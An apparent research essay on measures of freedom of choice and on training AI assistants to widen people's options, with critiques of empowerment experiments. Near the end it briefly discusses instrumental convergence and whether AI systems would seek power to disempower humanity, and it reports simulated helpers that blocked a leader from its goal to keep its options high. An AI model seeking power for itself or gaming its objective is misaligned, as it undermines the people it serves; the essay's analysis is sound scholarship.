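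People may also choose alike because they agree. Suppes considers a landslide of 90 per cent to 10 after a campaign in which everyone could speak freely, and he partly accepts the criticism that his measure would give this result a low score. He replies that studying the campaign itself would usually lead to much the same verdict as looking at the result. That may be fair for a national election, where near-unanimity is suspicious, but the woman who loves porridge still scores 0, as she did for effective empowerment. Suppes's measure avoids judging the options, but it treats variety in people's choices as a sign of freedom in itself.

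### Where counting goes wrong

Pattanaik and Xu supplied the first counterexample themselves. Suppose one menu offers only a train and another offers only a blue car, so the two menus tie. If we add a red car to both, independence implies that they still tie. Yet someone who can choose only the colour of her car surely has less choice than someone who can choose between a train and a car. Independence fails here because the red car is nearly a duplicate of the blue car but quite different from the train.

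Suppes's measure has the same defect. The economist Ken Binmore raised with him the example of an election between two politically identical candidates. If they split the vote evenly, the measure gives the election a full bit of freedom.

Amartya Sen objected that if we only count options, a menu of three dreadful ones offers as much freedom as a menu of three excellent ones, which he thought absurd. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, similarly denies that two situations are equally free just because each offers only one option. One option might guarantee a person enough to eat and her basic liberties, while the other might involve starvation and severe restrictions on those liberties.

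The best-known example comes from the philosopher Charles Taylor's *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1979), which compares Britain with communist Albania. Albania had banned religion but had few traffic lights. Traffic lights stop a Londoner many times a day, whereas many people worship once a week or never. If we count the actions that each country prevents, Albania might be the freer country. Taylor thought this was ridiculous because religion is central to people's lives and a wait at a junction is trivial. In his view, freedom depends on the significance of the purposes that obstacles frustrate, so measuring it requires some view about what matters in life.

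These cases matter beyond economics to anyone who wants an AI agent to stay neutral. An assistant scored only on the number of options people have could raise its score by painting a second car a different colour, and it would gain as much by adding a terrible option as an excellent one.

### Letting preferences decide

Sen's own remedy was to take account of people's preferences. In the simplest version, which Foster sets out, one option gives more freedom than another if the person prefers it, and a menu gives as much freedom as its best option. A menu of three excellent dishes therefore gives more freedom than a menu of three dreadful ones.

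But the unchosen options are now worth nothing. Foster's example is Jill, a new graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. On this ranking, she has as much freedom in a society where engineering is the only job open to her as in one where she could also teach, farm or practise law. If welfare means getting what one prefers, this is a ranking by welfare. An agent that used it would have to infer Jill's preferences, which option-maximising objectives were supposed to avoid.

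Foster also describes compromises that use both the number of options and preferences. One ranks menus by their best option and uses the number of options only to break ties, while another ranks them by the number of options and uses preferences only to break ties. Suppose Jill prefers engineering to teaching and teaching to farming. The preference-first ranking puts engineering alone above a choice between teaching and farming, while the count-first ranking puts it below. One can also average the two scores, or leave a pair unranked when they disagree. Any rule that ranks every pair determines how many mediocre options make up for the loss of a good one.

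Van Hees resists this approach, arguing that preferences affect the value of someone's freedom but aren't needed to measure how much freedom she has. One could then accept that a person with three dreadful options is as free as a person with three excellent ones, but add that the first person's freedom is worth less to her. This position is consistent, but it doesn't much help the designer of an assistant, who wants to know which set of options to provide.

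### Letting possible preferences decide

A more promising repair uses the preferences a person might have, instead of the ones she has now. Jill may be undecided between engineering and teaching, or she may change her mind later. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (Foster, 1993) develops a ranking on this basis, in which one menu offers at least as much effective freedom as another if its best option is at least as good under every preference she might have.

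Suppose the woman who cooks badly might rank beef first and lentils last, or might become a vegetarian and rank lentils first. A menu of beef and lentils is then better than a menu of beef, pork and lamb, even though it has fewer options, because it is just as good for her if she wants beef and better if she wants lentils. Near-duplicates add little on this ranking, because the difference between them matters under few possible preferences. A dreadful option adds nothing if nobody would choose it over the rest of the menu.

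How we rank menus depends on which preferences we admit. If we admit only one, we rank menus by their best option. If we admit every logically possible preference, we can rank one menu above another only when it contains everything on the other and something more. We could still rank the remaining menus by giving each preference a probability and averaging the value of each menu's best option, as the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed. But Foster notes that when all possible preferences are equally likely, Arrow's method can lead back to ranking menus by their number of options.

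As a compromise between these extremes, Pattanaik and Xu later suggested using the preferences that a reasonable person might have. Gravel then no longer counts as a valuable option, but someone must decide whether it is reasonable to want to fast to death, or to enter a convent and own nothing. This judgement is milder than deciding what a particular woman should eat, because it only limits which wants count as reasonable and leaves her free within those limits. It is still a judgement about what is worth wanting, and when people's wants fall outside the limits, the options they care about most are not counted.

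Two of the measures for AI agents already work this way. POWER, which averages the best attainable reward across many possible reward functions, is Arrow's calculation extended to sequences of actions. Heitzig and Potham's individual power adds up a person's prospects of achieving each goal in a set of possible goals. A designer answers the economists' question about which preferences to admit by choosing the reward functions or the goals.

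### Weighing the differences between options

Other repairs leave out preferences and measure how different the options are. Klemisch-Ahlert represents options as points in a space and measures the range they span, so an option lying between two others adds nothing. Van Hees finds this odd when the options are political opinions people may express, because a country that permitted only the far left and the far right would then offer as much freedom of speech as one that also permitted everything in between. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this conclusion, arguing that the extremes matter most in free speech.

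Pattanaik and Xu tried sorting similar options into groups and counting the groups. The red and blue cars then count as one option, but the method ignores degrees of difference. If trains and buses are in different groups, a choice between a train and a bus scores the same as a choice between a train and a glass of wine.

Van Hees proved that contradictions follow from several precise versions of the intuitive idea that a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the options already on the menu. The most familiar version defines a new option's distance from a menu as its distance from the nearest option on that menu. Holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks can illustrate his result for this version.

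A one-week holiday and a four-week holiday offer equal freedom when each is the only option. Suppose we add a three-week holiday to both menus. It is two weeks away from the option in the first menu and one week away from the option in the second, so {1, 3} offers more freedom than {3, 4}. If we then add a two-week holiday, it is one week away from the nearest option in each menu, so the ranking stays the same and {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}. But if we add the two-week holiday first, {2, 4} beats {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday then makes {2, 3, 4} beat {1, 2, 3}. The distance to the nearest option leaves out too much information about the rest of the menu.

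Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe found a way to measure diversity without this inconsistency. They describe each option by its attributes, such as being a car or being red, and give each attribute $F$ a weight $\lambda_F$. The diversity of a menu $A$ is the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has:

$$V(A) = \sum_{F\,:\,\text{some option in } A \text{ has } F} \lambda_F.$$

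Each attribute counts once, no matter how many options share it. Suppose each kind of vehicle has a weight of 10 and each colour a weight of 1. A blue car and a red car score $10 + 1 + 1 = 12$, while a blue train and a red car score $10 + 10 + 1 + 1 = 22$. We could treat Taylor's example the same way, by giving a large weight to being an act of worship and a tiny one to crossing a junction without waiting.

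The formula gives no reason to assign worship the larger weight. Suppes faced this problem when he answered Binmore. He replaced individual candidates with types, defined by the properties relevant to the election, so that an election between two candidates who share all those properties scores zero. He then noted that properties differ in importance, since almost all voters care more about foreign policy than about the budget for national parks. Someone has to decide which properties are relevant and how much each matters.

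Measuring diversity also fails to answer Sen's objection unless the weights reflect the options' quality as well as their differences. Starving, freezing and drowning are very different from one another, so a choice among them would score as diverse even though all three are bad. Klemisch-Ahlert's weighted count answers the objection by giving every option a positive weight and adding up the weights. An option that violates human rights would then count for very little, and the designer would be relying openly on a theory of human rights.

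### Carter's physical measure

Ian Carter rejects all these weights. In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), he argues that a person's overall freedom is a physical fact about which actions are open or closed to her, and that we can estimate it by dividing space and time into small units and counting. He also thinks that freedom has value whatever the particular options are. If we weighted options by their worth, he argues, calling freedom valuable would only mean that valuable options are valuable, so a measure of freedom as a distinct good has to leave other goods out.

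The physical approach explains some of the counterexamples surprisingly well. A red car and a blue car can take the same roads to the same places, so owning both allows few movements that owning one does not. A train duplicates less of what a car can do. Van Hees notes that Carter argues against treating diversity as a separate part of freedom.

Carter can also address traffic lights, because he counts combinations of actions that a person could perform together over a stretch of time. Suppose a day has ten moments and a person can do any of ten things at each, which gives $10^{10}$ possible days. A red light that prevents one action at one moment rules out a tenth of them. A ban that prevents worship at every moment leaves $0.9^{10}$ of them, or about 35 per cent, and so rules out about 65 per cent. On these figures, a person would have to meet a red light at all ten moments to lose as many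 possible days as under the ban.

This answers the crude count of how often each country stops its citizens, but I doubt it would satisfy Taylor. It makes the comparison depend on the number of traffic lights, so a city with enough of them would still come out as less free than a country without religion. Taylor thinks no number of traffic lights could have that effect.

The size of Carter's units is less of a problem than it looks. If we halve the spacing of a grid on the floor, every room has four times as many positions, but a room twice as large as its neighbour still has twice as many. The harder problem is that physical differences are a poor guide to what people care about. An assistant would give the woman more physical configurations to choose among by having a heap of sand delivered than by getting her a library card. Carter could reply that the sand does give her more freedom and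 that freedom isn't everything. But an agent told to maximise only that quantity would still choose the sand.

### The description decides the score

An AI agent works only with a description of the world. The designer's list of variables, or the features that a trained model distinguishes, determine which outcomes count as different. Rommeswinkel, citing the economist Robert Sugden, points out that the result of every measure of freedom of choice depends on how one divides up the outcomes. In Rommeswinkel's own theory, the policy maker divides them up and has to decide, for instance, whether arriving at work late is a different outcome from arriving on time.

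Take an apple on a table, with a person beside it who has no knife, and an assistant that can cut the apple into eighths. Whether cutting it gives her more options depends on what the state records:

| What the state records | Apple whole | Apple cut into eighths |
|---|---|---|
| How many pieces she takes | 2 outcomes (1 bit) | 9 outcomes (3.17 bits) |
| Whether she eats any apple | 2 outcomes (1 bit) | 2 outcomes (1 bit) |
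| Whether she eats it now, bakes it whole, stores it for the winter or throws it away | 4 outcomes (2 bits) | 2 outcomes (1 bit) |

An assistant that maximises the number of outcomes will cut the apple under the first description, be indifferent under the second and leave it whole under the third, although all three descriptions are true. If the state also records which of the eight pieces she takes, cutting the apple gives her $2^8 = 256$ outcomes, or 8 bits, so the assistant will cut up all the fruit in the bowl.

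Describing the state in more detail doesn't make the description more neutral. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues argue against empowerment using the example of idle switches, which raise a person's score as long as the state description includes them. The switches stop counting only if somebody decides that they don't matter.

Recording only what the person can perceive, as the original definition of empowerment does, doesn't give a neutral description either. It would include the colour of a car and the number of slices on a plate, but could leave out the loss of a pension, which the person may not notice for years.

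### The neutral part of the measure

Some menus can be compared without choosing weights for their options. Klemisch-Ahlert considers every ranking produced by giving each option a positive weight and adding up the weights, and shows that these rankings all agree about two different menus only when one contains everything on the other. If an assistant repairs the woman's oven and she can still do everything she could do before, her options have increased whatever positive weights are used.

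Such a comparison also holds under most ways of describing the outcomes. If she can still reach every outcome on a detailed list that she could reach before, she will have at least as many options as before on any coarser list that merges some of those outcomes. Cutting the apple fails this test because she can no longer have the whole apple.

Few of an assistant's choices are so simple. Repairing the oven costs money that could have paid for a bus pass, so either purchase opens some options and closes others. To compare them, the agent must judge how much baked dinners differ from one another and how much they matter compared with trips across town. The woman still decides for herself what to do, but she can't choose the bus if the agent spent the money on the oven because the designer's description counted every kind of loaf as a separate outcome and lumped all the places she might go together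 as "out".

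## Training assistants to widen a person's options

Most agents with an option-maximising objective are trained with reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a reward after each step and gradually changes its policy to collect more reward. To train the agent to widen a person's options, its designers make the reward depend on a measure of those options.

Exact empowerment is usually too slow to compute for training assistants. It requires searching for the best distribution over all the person's action sequences, and four possible actions at each of ten steps already give more than a million sequences. Researchers have therefore trained assistants on substitutes that are faster to compute. They began with small simulated worlds, and in 2025 one group applied the idea to language models.

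### The spread of random futures

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, added a bonus for the human's empowerment to an ordinary reward:

$$R(s_a,s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h).$$

Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the agent and the human, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the bonus. The original reward covers anything else the agent should do, such as avoiding collisions.

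The bonus is estimated quickly by simulating a few random action sequences, called rollouts, from the current state and computing the variance of their end points. If obstacles hem a person in, all the rollouts end close together and the variance is small.

Variance is only a rough guide to the number of options. Suppose a woman in a corridor of eleven squares, numbered 0 to 10, is equally likely to end up on any of them. The variance of her position is 10, and her empowerment is 3.46 bits. If she could reach only the two ends, the variance would rise to 25, but her empowerment would fall to 1 bit. Random disturbances also spread the end points without giving her any control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut assumes equal noise in every state.

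In Du and colleagues' first test, a simulated person headed for a goal square on a grid, but blocks too heavy for her to move stood in the way. A helper could move the blocks but did not know which square was the goal. They compared helpers that maximised empowerment, or its rollout substitute, with helpers that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which she reached the goal, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

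| Helper | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Maximises the variance of rollouts | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |

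Inference worked best when the helper had a short and correct list of goals. Otherwise, the helper sometimes put a block on the simulated person's goal. The person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the helper no new information, so both stayed stuck until the trial timed out after 1,000 steps. An empowerment-maximising helper would have moved the block because it was in the person's way. The comparison is somewhat unfair to inference, since a real person would have pointed at the block or complained.

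Du and colleagues then tested copilots in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The software copilot shared the controls with the pilot. It received data on the craft's motion and the pilot's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the landing site. They trained one copilot only on the game's reward for landing at the site, and another on that reward plus the rollout bonus, with a weight of 0.001.

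The bonus raised successful landings from 8.5 to 30.7 per cent for a simulated pilot that pressed the wrong control 30 per cent of the time. It made almost no difference for a pilot that tended to repeat its previous action (37.3 per cent with the bonus, 38.4 without).

Twenty people then played 50 games with each copilot. They landed successfully in 17 per cent of games with the ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with the one given the bonus. If the bonus had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 such studies.

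The players also rated the copilots on a seven-point scale. They agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4, against 5.55). They also gave it a higher score for leaving them sufficient control (4.7, against 3.6), but that difference was not significant after correcting for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that it steadied the craft but gave them somewhat less control of the side thrusters.

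Both copilots received a reward for landing where the player was meant to land, so the study shows that a small bonus for options can improve an agent that is already learning the task. Du and colleagues did not test options as the sole objective, and when they gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot just hovered.

### Learning from the other agent's movements

Rollouts require a simulator in which the helper can try out imaginary futures. Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. They defined three measures of the choice open to another agent, which they called the leader:

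- Discrete choice is the number of states that the leader can reach within $n$ steps.
- Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, which the helper can estimate from samples.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action.

The full state includes both the leader's and the helper's positions, so a helper could raise the entropy just by moving around. To prevent this, Franzmeyer and colleagues compute entropic choice for a given sequence of the helper's actions.

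The measures were tested on two small grids, with a leader that had already learned to go for an apple. On one grid, a door separated the leader from the apple and stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later choice learned to stand on the switch.

On the other grid, the apple lay at the end of a hallway and the leader needed no help to reach it. Far-sighted helpers stayed out of the way. But helpers that had a short horizon and still valued later choice blocked the entrance, because a leader in a dead end can reach few squares in the next few steps. The objective was meant to avoid paternalism, but it led these helpers to keep the leader from the apple in order to preserve the leader's options.

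Franzmeyer and colleagues also ran the method of Du and colleagues on both grids, with horizons of 1, 3 and 12 steps. None of these horizons worked on both grids. The helper opened the door only with a horizon of 3, and it blocked the hallway with horizons of 3 and 12. A helper rewarded whenever the leader got the apple succeeded every time.

The experiments in larger worlds used immediate choice, the measure that requires the least computation. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader had 55.3 per cent of the maximum immediate choice when its partner cooperated and 19.1 per cent when its partner moved at random. A helper trained to maximise the leader's immediate choice eventually did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward.

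This success depended on the leader's competence, because immediate choice, like effective empowerment, is high for anyone who acts at random. Franzmeyer and colleagues also computed the score directly from the leader's policy, whereas an observer would have to estimate that policy.

In a game of tag, three helpers trained to widen a leader's options learned to shield it from its pursuers, and did so better than helpers trained on the leader's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this was because the leader's range of options changes at every step, whereas its reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it. If so, the advantage came from frequent feedback, which a designer could also provide by rewarding helpers for the leader's distance from its pursuers.

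### Learning which actions make a difference

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces rollouts with neural networks that estimate effective empowerment. To do this, the networks have to compare the probability of a future state $s^+$ given the human's action with its probability before we know her action:

$$\log \frac{P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(s^+\mid s,a^R)}.$$

Suppose a cook picks up an onion, and this gives a probability of 0.8 that soup is in the pot at some later moment. Averaged over everything she might have done, the probability is 0.4. The ratio is 2, so its base-2 logarithm is 1 bit. If her action made no difference, the ratio would be 1 and its logarithm 0. The average of this logarithm over her actions and the states that follow is the mutual information between them.

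Estimating such probabilities directly is difficult when the state is an image. Myers and colleagues instead train networks to produce three representations, each a list of numbers:

- $\phi(s,a^R,a^H)$ represents the present state together with the actions of the robot and the human.
- $\phi'(s,a^R)$ represents the same situation without the human's action.
- $\psi(s^+)$ represents a future state.

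The training method, called contrastive learning, resembles a matching exercise. From recorded play, it takes $N$ moments and, for each one, a state that followed some time later. Let $x_i$ be the representation of moment $i$ and $y_i$ that of the state that followed it. The networks learn to increase

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{x_i^\top y_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i^\top y_j}},$$

together with a similar sum that matches future states to moments. The inner product $x_i^\top y_j$ is a score for how well moment $i$ fits future $j$, and the fraction is the probability of choosing the right future out of the $N$ on offer. With four futures, a score of 3 for the right one and 0 for the others gives a probability of 0.87, compared with 0.25 for a blind guess.

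The networks do this exercise once with $\phi$ and once with $\phi'$. After enough training, and apart from constants, $\phi^\top\psi$ is the logarithm of $P(s^+\mid s,a^R,a^H)/P(s^+)$, and $\phi'^\top\psi$ is the logarithm of $P(s^+\mid s,a^R)/P(s^+)$. When we subtract one from the other, $P(s^+)$ cancels and leaves the ratio we wanted. The helper's reward is therefore

$$r = \big(\phi(s,a^R,a^H)-\phi'(s,a^R)\big)^\top\psi(s^+).$$

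The helper learns to maximise this reward through reinforcement learning, while the networks keep learning from new play. It must be able to see the human's actions, but it doesn't need a simulator or a list of goals. It also has to plan ahead, since a version that maximised only its immediate reward did far worse.

Myers and colleagues prove a theorem linking effective empowerment to the human's reward, and they also tested their method. On the block-moving grid with two blocks, their helper learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' helper but eventually performed as well. With five, seven or ten blocks, it did much better than Du and colleagues' helper, which did worse than one that moved at random.

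The harder test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained by imitation took the human's role. The table shows the average rewards in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inference | Variance of rollouts | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
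| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

In Cramped Room, effective empowerment scored 91.33 and reward inference 39.24, but a random helper scored 69.26, so this version of reward inference was worse than acting at random. Effective empowerment scored 32 per cent higher than the random helper in Cramped Room, 21 per cent higher in Asymmetric Advantages and 40 per cent higher in Coordination Ring. These are solid improvements, but they give little indication of how the method would compare with reward inference that worked.

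In Coordination Ring, the trained helper waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full. Following the cook's lead made her choice of pot matter more. A helper built to finish dishes might have gone to the fuller pot instead.

### Stopping where the programmer has a choice

Coding assistants suggest code as a programmer types. They often write a long block that contains a wrong assumption, which the programmer then has to find and fix. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried to build an assistant that writes the predictable parts and stops when the programmer has a decision to make. As far as they know, they were the first to train a language model to increase a human's empowerment.

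Their reasoning is that predictable text carries little information. Someone who types a line that anyone could have guessed is exerting little influence over the program, so the assistant may as well type it for her. The method needs only finished programs and no ratings of suggestions:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
2. Have a language model calculate how likely each token after the cut is, given everything before it. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
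3. Multiply these probabilities together one by one, and stop before the product falls below a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to write the text up to that point and then stop.

If $\ell_{1:n}$ is the text before the cut and $\hat\pi$ is the language model's probability, the length of the suggestion is

$$i^* = \max\{\,i : -\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid\ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\}.$$

The product of the probabilities must therefore stay above $2^{-\eta}$. Suppose a programmer is writing a loop and the next four tokens have probabilities 0.95, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.30. The fourth token is the name of the list to loop over. The running product is 0.95, 0.92, 0.83 and 0.25. With $\eta = 0.32$, the product must stay above 0.80, so the assistant learns to write the first three tokens and leave the name of the list to the programmer.

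The formula is only loosely related to empowerment. Its logarithm is a rough estimate of the text's entropy, and the entropy of the programmer's next token is an upper limit on how much information that token can give about later text. A predictable token must therefore have little influence on later text, but an unpredictable one can also have little, as when a variable's name is hard to guess but makes no difference to what the program does.

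The method also never calculates what the programmer could go on to do. A designer who had never heard of empowerment might arrive at the same procedure by telling the assistant to stop whenever it was unsure. The experiments can't distinguish between the two ideas, because both predict that such an assistant will be useful.

For the main tests, Ellis and colleagues had a larger language model play the programmer. It read a problem from a programming contest, accepted or rejected each suggestion and then added up to ten tokens of its own. The same model had written the programs the assistants trained on. The table shows how often the finished code passed every test on 554 problems. The fine-tuned baseline learned to write the next 20 tokens, whatever they were.

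| Simulated programmer | Assistant | Stops at choices | Fine-tuned on 20 tokens | No extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 9.7% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 14.5% | 16.1% |

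Ellis and colleagues report in their abstract an average improvement of 192 per cent over a fine-tuned baseline, but the results in the table don't support that figure. The average improvement over the 20-token baseline is about 117 per cent with Gemma as the programmer and 98 per cent with Llama. Only one of the six pairings, the smaller Llama assisting the larger one, comes close to 192 per cent.

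The baseline is weak, which would make even a doubling less impressive. With Llama as the programmer, training on 20 tokens left all three assistants worse than they had been without it. Ellis and colleagues also tried assistants with no extra training whose suggestions stopped after ten tokens. With Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer, this gave a success rate of 19.8 per cent, within the margin of error of the new method's 21.8 per cent. Ellis and colleagues don't report how often the simulated programmers succeeded without an assistant.

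Eighteen people then tried the assistant. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first for 25 minutes without help and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant used the new method, and the other was the same model with no extra training and a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion. The study did not include the fine-tuned baseline.

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using the new assistant more ($p = 0.015$). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Participants accepted 8.08 per cent of its suggestions, compared with 6.18 per cent of the other assistant's, and later deleted 9.56 characters per accepted suggestion instead of 12.91. The new assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with the other's 333, and they were about half as long. These averages imply that people accepted fewer of its suggestions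 in total, roughly 17 each compared with 21. Ellis and colleagues do not report whether either assistant helped anyone solve the problem.

The version that people used also had a much looser threshold than in the simulations. Ellis and colleagues set $\eta$ to 4 after a pilot study, so the product of the probabilities only had to stay above one sixteenth. In the loop example, this assistant would have gone on to write the name of the list. People evidently liked an assistant that stopped sooner than its rival, but it still made some choices for them.

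### Task success and welfare

The two user studies involved a total of 38 people. In all the other experiments, software simulated the person the assistant was meant to help. Apart from the ratings and records of use in the two user studies, the experiments mostly measured success at a task, such as landing a spacecraft or passing a set of tests. The experimenters chose the goal in advance and kept it the same throughout each trial.

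Such tests can show that widening someone's options is a workable substitute for knowing her goal, but not how an option-maximising assistant would serve a person who has several goals or changes her mind. Yet these are the people whose goals its designers most want to avoid guessing. The tests also leave out third parties, whereas *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses falls in empowerment to measure lost human agency.

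None of the four papers measured welfare over time. The closest measures were questions about control, ease and enjoyment after a single session. None of the papers tested what people could do once the assistant was gone, although a person's options depend partly on her own abilities. An assistant that typed all her routine code for a year might leave her less able to write it herself, and a 15-minute trial would not reveal this.

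### Training on individual power

Heitzig and Potham's individual power requires a different kind of training, because the robot needs a list of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue them. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham propose two ways to compute a reward from individual power. In a small world, the robot can work backwards from the final states. In a larger one, it can approximate the reward by reinforcement learning inside a model of the world.

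The robot predicts a person's behaviour by assuming that she is cautious and expects the worst action it has not ruled out. Heitzig and Potham don't claim that this is realistic, but include it to give the robot a reason to make commitments. If a household assistant might lock the kitchen at night, a cautious woman would not plan to cook late. Once it has promised never to lock the kitchen at night, she can plan to cook then, and so can achieve more goals. The helpers that Du, Franzmeyer, Myers and their colleagues trained had no comparable way to make promises.

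The robot also maximises its objective only "softly", which means that it chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best one. If $Q_r(s,a)$ is the long-term value of action $a$ in state $s$, which is always negative in their system, the robot chooses $a$ with probability proportional to

$$(-Q_r(s,a))^{-\beta_r}.$$

With $\beta_r = 2$, for example, a robot choosing between an action worth −1 and one worth −2 gives them weights of 1 and one quarter, so it chooses the better action 80 per cent of the time. This randomness is meant to limit the damage from pursuing an imperfect measure too hard.

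The 2026 version of the theory keeps this soft choice. Heitzig and Potham expect to derive the list of possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general, so the robot would not need data about any particular person's goals. They leave larger-scale estimation and tests of whether the approach works to a companion paper.

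## The argument that options can stand in for welfare

None of the experiments measured welfare over time, so the claim that having more options improves people's lives needs support from theory. The simplest argument comes from economics and concerns a person choosing from a menu. Computer scientists have tried to prove something similar about power and empowerment.

### Larger menus

Suppose the woman who cooks badly always picks the best dish on offer, and let $u(x)$ be how good dish $x$ is for her. A menu is then worth as much to her as its best dish. If an assistant enlarges menu $A$ to menu $B$ without removing anything,

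$$\max_{x\in A}u(x)\le\max_{x\in B}u(x),$$

because she can still have whatever she would have chosen before. The assistant can be sure of this without knowing anything about $u$.

The result doesn't guarantee that more options will make her better off. If porridge is her favourite dish and is already on the menu, adding a thousand others leaves her exactly as well off as before. The result also applies only when one menu includes everything on the other, so it can't settle the choice between the oven and the bus pass.

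### Tastes that a person can't predict

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, explained why people pay to keep options open, even though someone who knows that she will want steak has no reason to pay extra for a restaurant that also serves salad. He considered a person who ranks menus now and will choose from one of them later, and imposed two main conditions on her ranking. First, she likes every menu at least as much as any smaller menu it contains. Second, if adding certain dishes to a menu is worth nothing to her, adding them to any larger menu that contains the first is also worth nothing.

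Kreps proved that a person who meets these conditions ranks menus as if she were unsure of her future tastes. There is some list $S$ of tastes she might turn out to have, and she values a menu by

$$V(A)=\sum_{s\in S}\max_{x\in A}U(x,s),$$

where $U(x,s)$ is the value of dish $x$ if her taste turns out to be $s$, weighted by how likely that taste is.

For example, say there is a 60 per cent chance that she will feel like steak tonight, in which case steak is worth 10 to her and salad 4. Otherwise she will feel like salad, and steak is worth 2 and salad 8. A restaurant that serves only steak is worth $0.6\times10+0.4\times2=6.8$, and one that serves only salad is worth 5.6. A restaurant that serves both is worth $0.6\times10+0.4\times8=9.2$, so she should be willing to give up to 2.4 to have salad on the menu as well as steak.

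This is a good reason for an assistant to keep options open for her, but not to maximise their number. A third dish that she wouldn't choose in either mood adds nothing to $V$, although it raises the count from two to three. In Ahn and Sarver's model, from *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (2013), an extra option makes a menu better for someone only if there is some chance that she will choose it, so availability is good for her only as a means.

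Her ranking of menus also doesn't show how likely she thinks each taste is, because a 50 per cent chance of a craving worth 10 has the same effect on $V$ as a 10 per cent chance of a craving worth 50. Ahn and Sarver show that combining the ranking with a record of what she later orders can separate how likely she thinks a craving is from how much it is worth. The record can also suggest that she was wrong about her future tastes, for example if she keeps paying for restaurants with salad on the menu but orders steak every time.

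Without the second of Kreps's conditions, a preference for larger menus reveals even less. Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, prove that any such ranking fits a person who is extremely pessimistic about her tastes and values each menu by how well it would serve her in the worst case. In the example, a pessimist would value steak alone at 2, salad alone at 4 and both together at 8. Like the woman who averages, she prefers both dishes to one, but unlike her, she prefers salad alone to steak alone. An assistant that has to give up one dish therefore can't tell which to keep just from knowing that a person likes having a choice.

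### Power as a means to most goals

In the economists' argument, the person has a list of tastes in mind. A more ambitious argument is meant to apply whatever a person wants, because money, health and knowledge are useful for almost any purpose. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Ellis and colleagues rely on it when they say that an empowering assistant helps the most people without inferring anyone's goal, because it takes broadly useful actions.

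Most of the debate about instrumental convergence concerns whether AI systems will seek power for themselves. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes two claims that writers often conflate. The first is that certain things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue those things. Thorstad argues that leading defences of instrumental convergence fail to show that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity.

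The case for empowering people needs only the claim that power is useful, since the assistant is designed to pursue power for the person. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of that claim within a general theory of decisions. It defines power in several ways and shows that each is, to a different degree, a convergent instrumental goal.

Even so, one of Thorstad's objections also applies to assistants. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Presumably he wouldn't want an assistant to rob one for him either. Even if power would help with each of a person's goals, she may not want every available increase in it, because gaining power can mean giving up something else she cares about.

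### Cannell's case for empowering people

Jacob Cannell makes the boldest version of the argument in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), where he claims that a safe AI system doesn't need an accurate model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us." He is referring to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system at least as capable as people in general.

Cannell starts with a selfish AGI that maximises its own empowerment. To plan well, it would need a workable estimate of empowerment and a model of the world that included itself and other agents. An altruistic AGI could apply the same estimate and model to people. He infers that most objections to the feasibility of the altruistic AGI also apply to the selfish one, so people who fear the selfish one can't easily dismiss the altruistic one as impossible.

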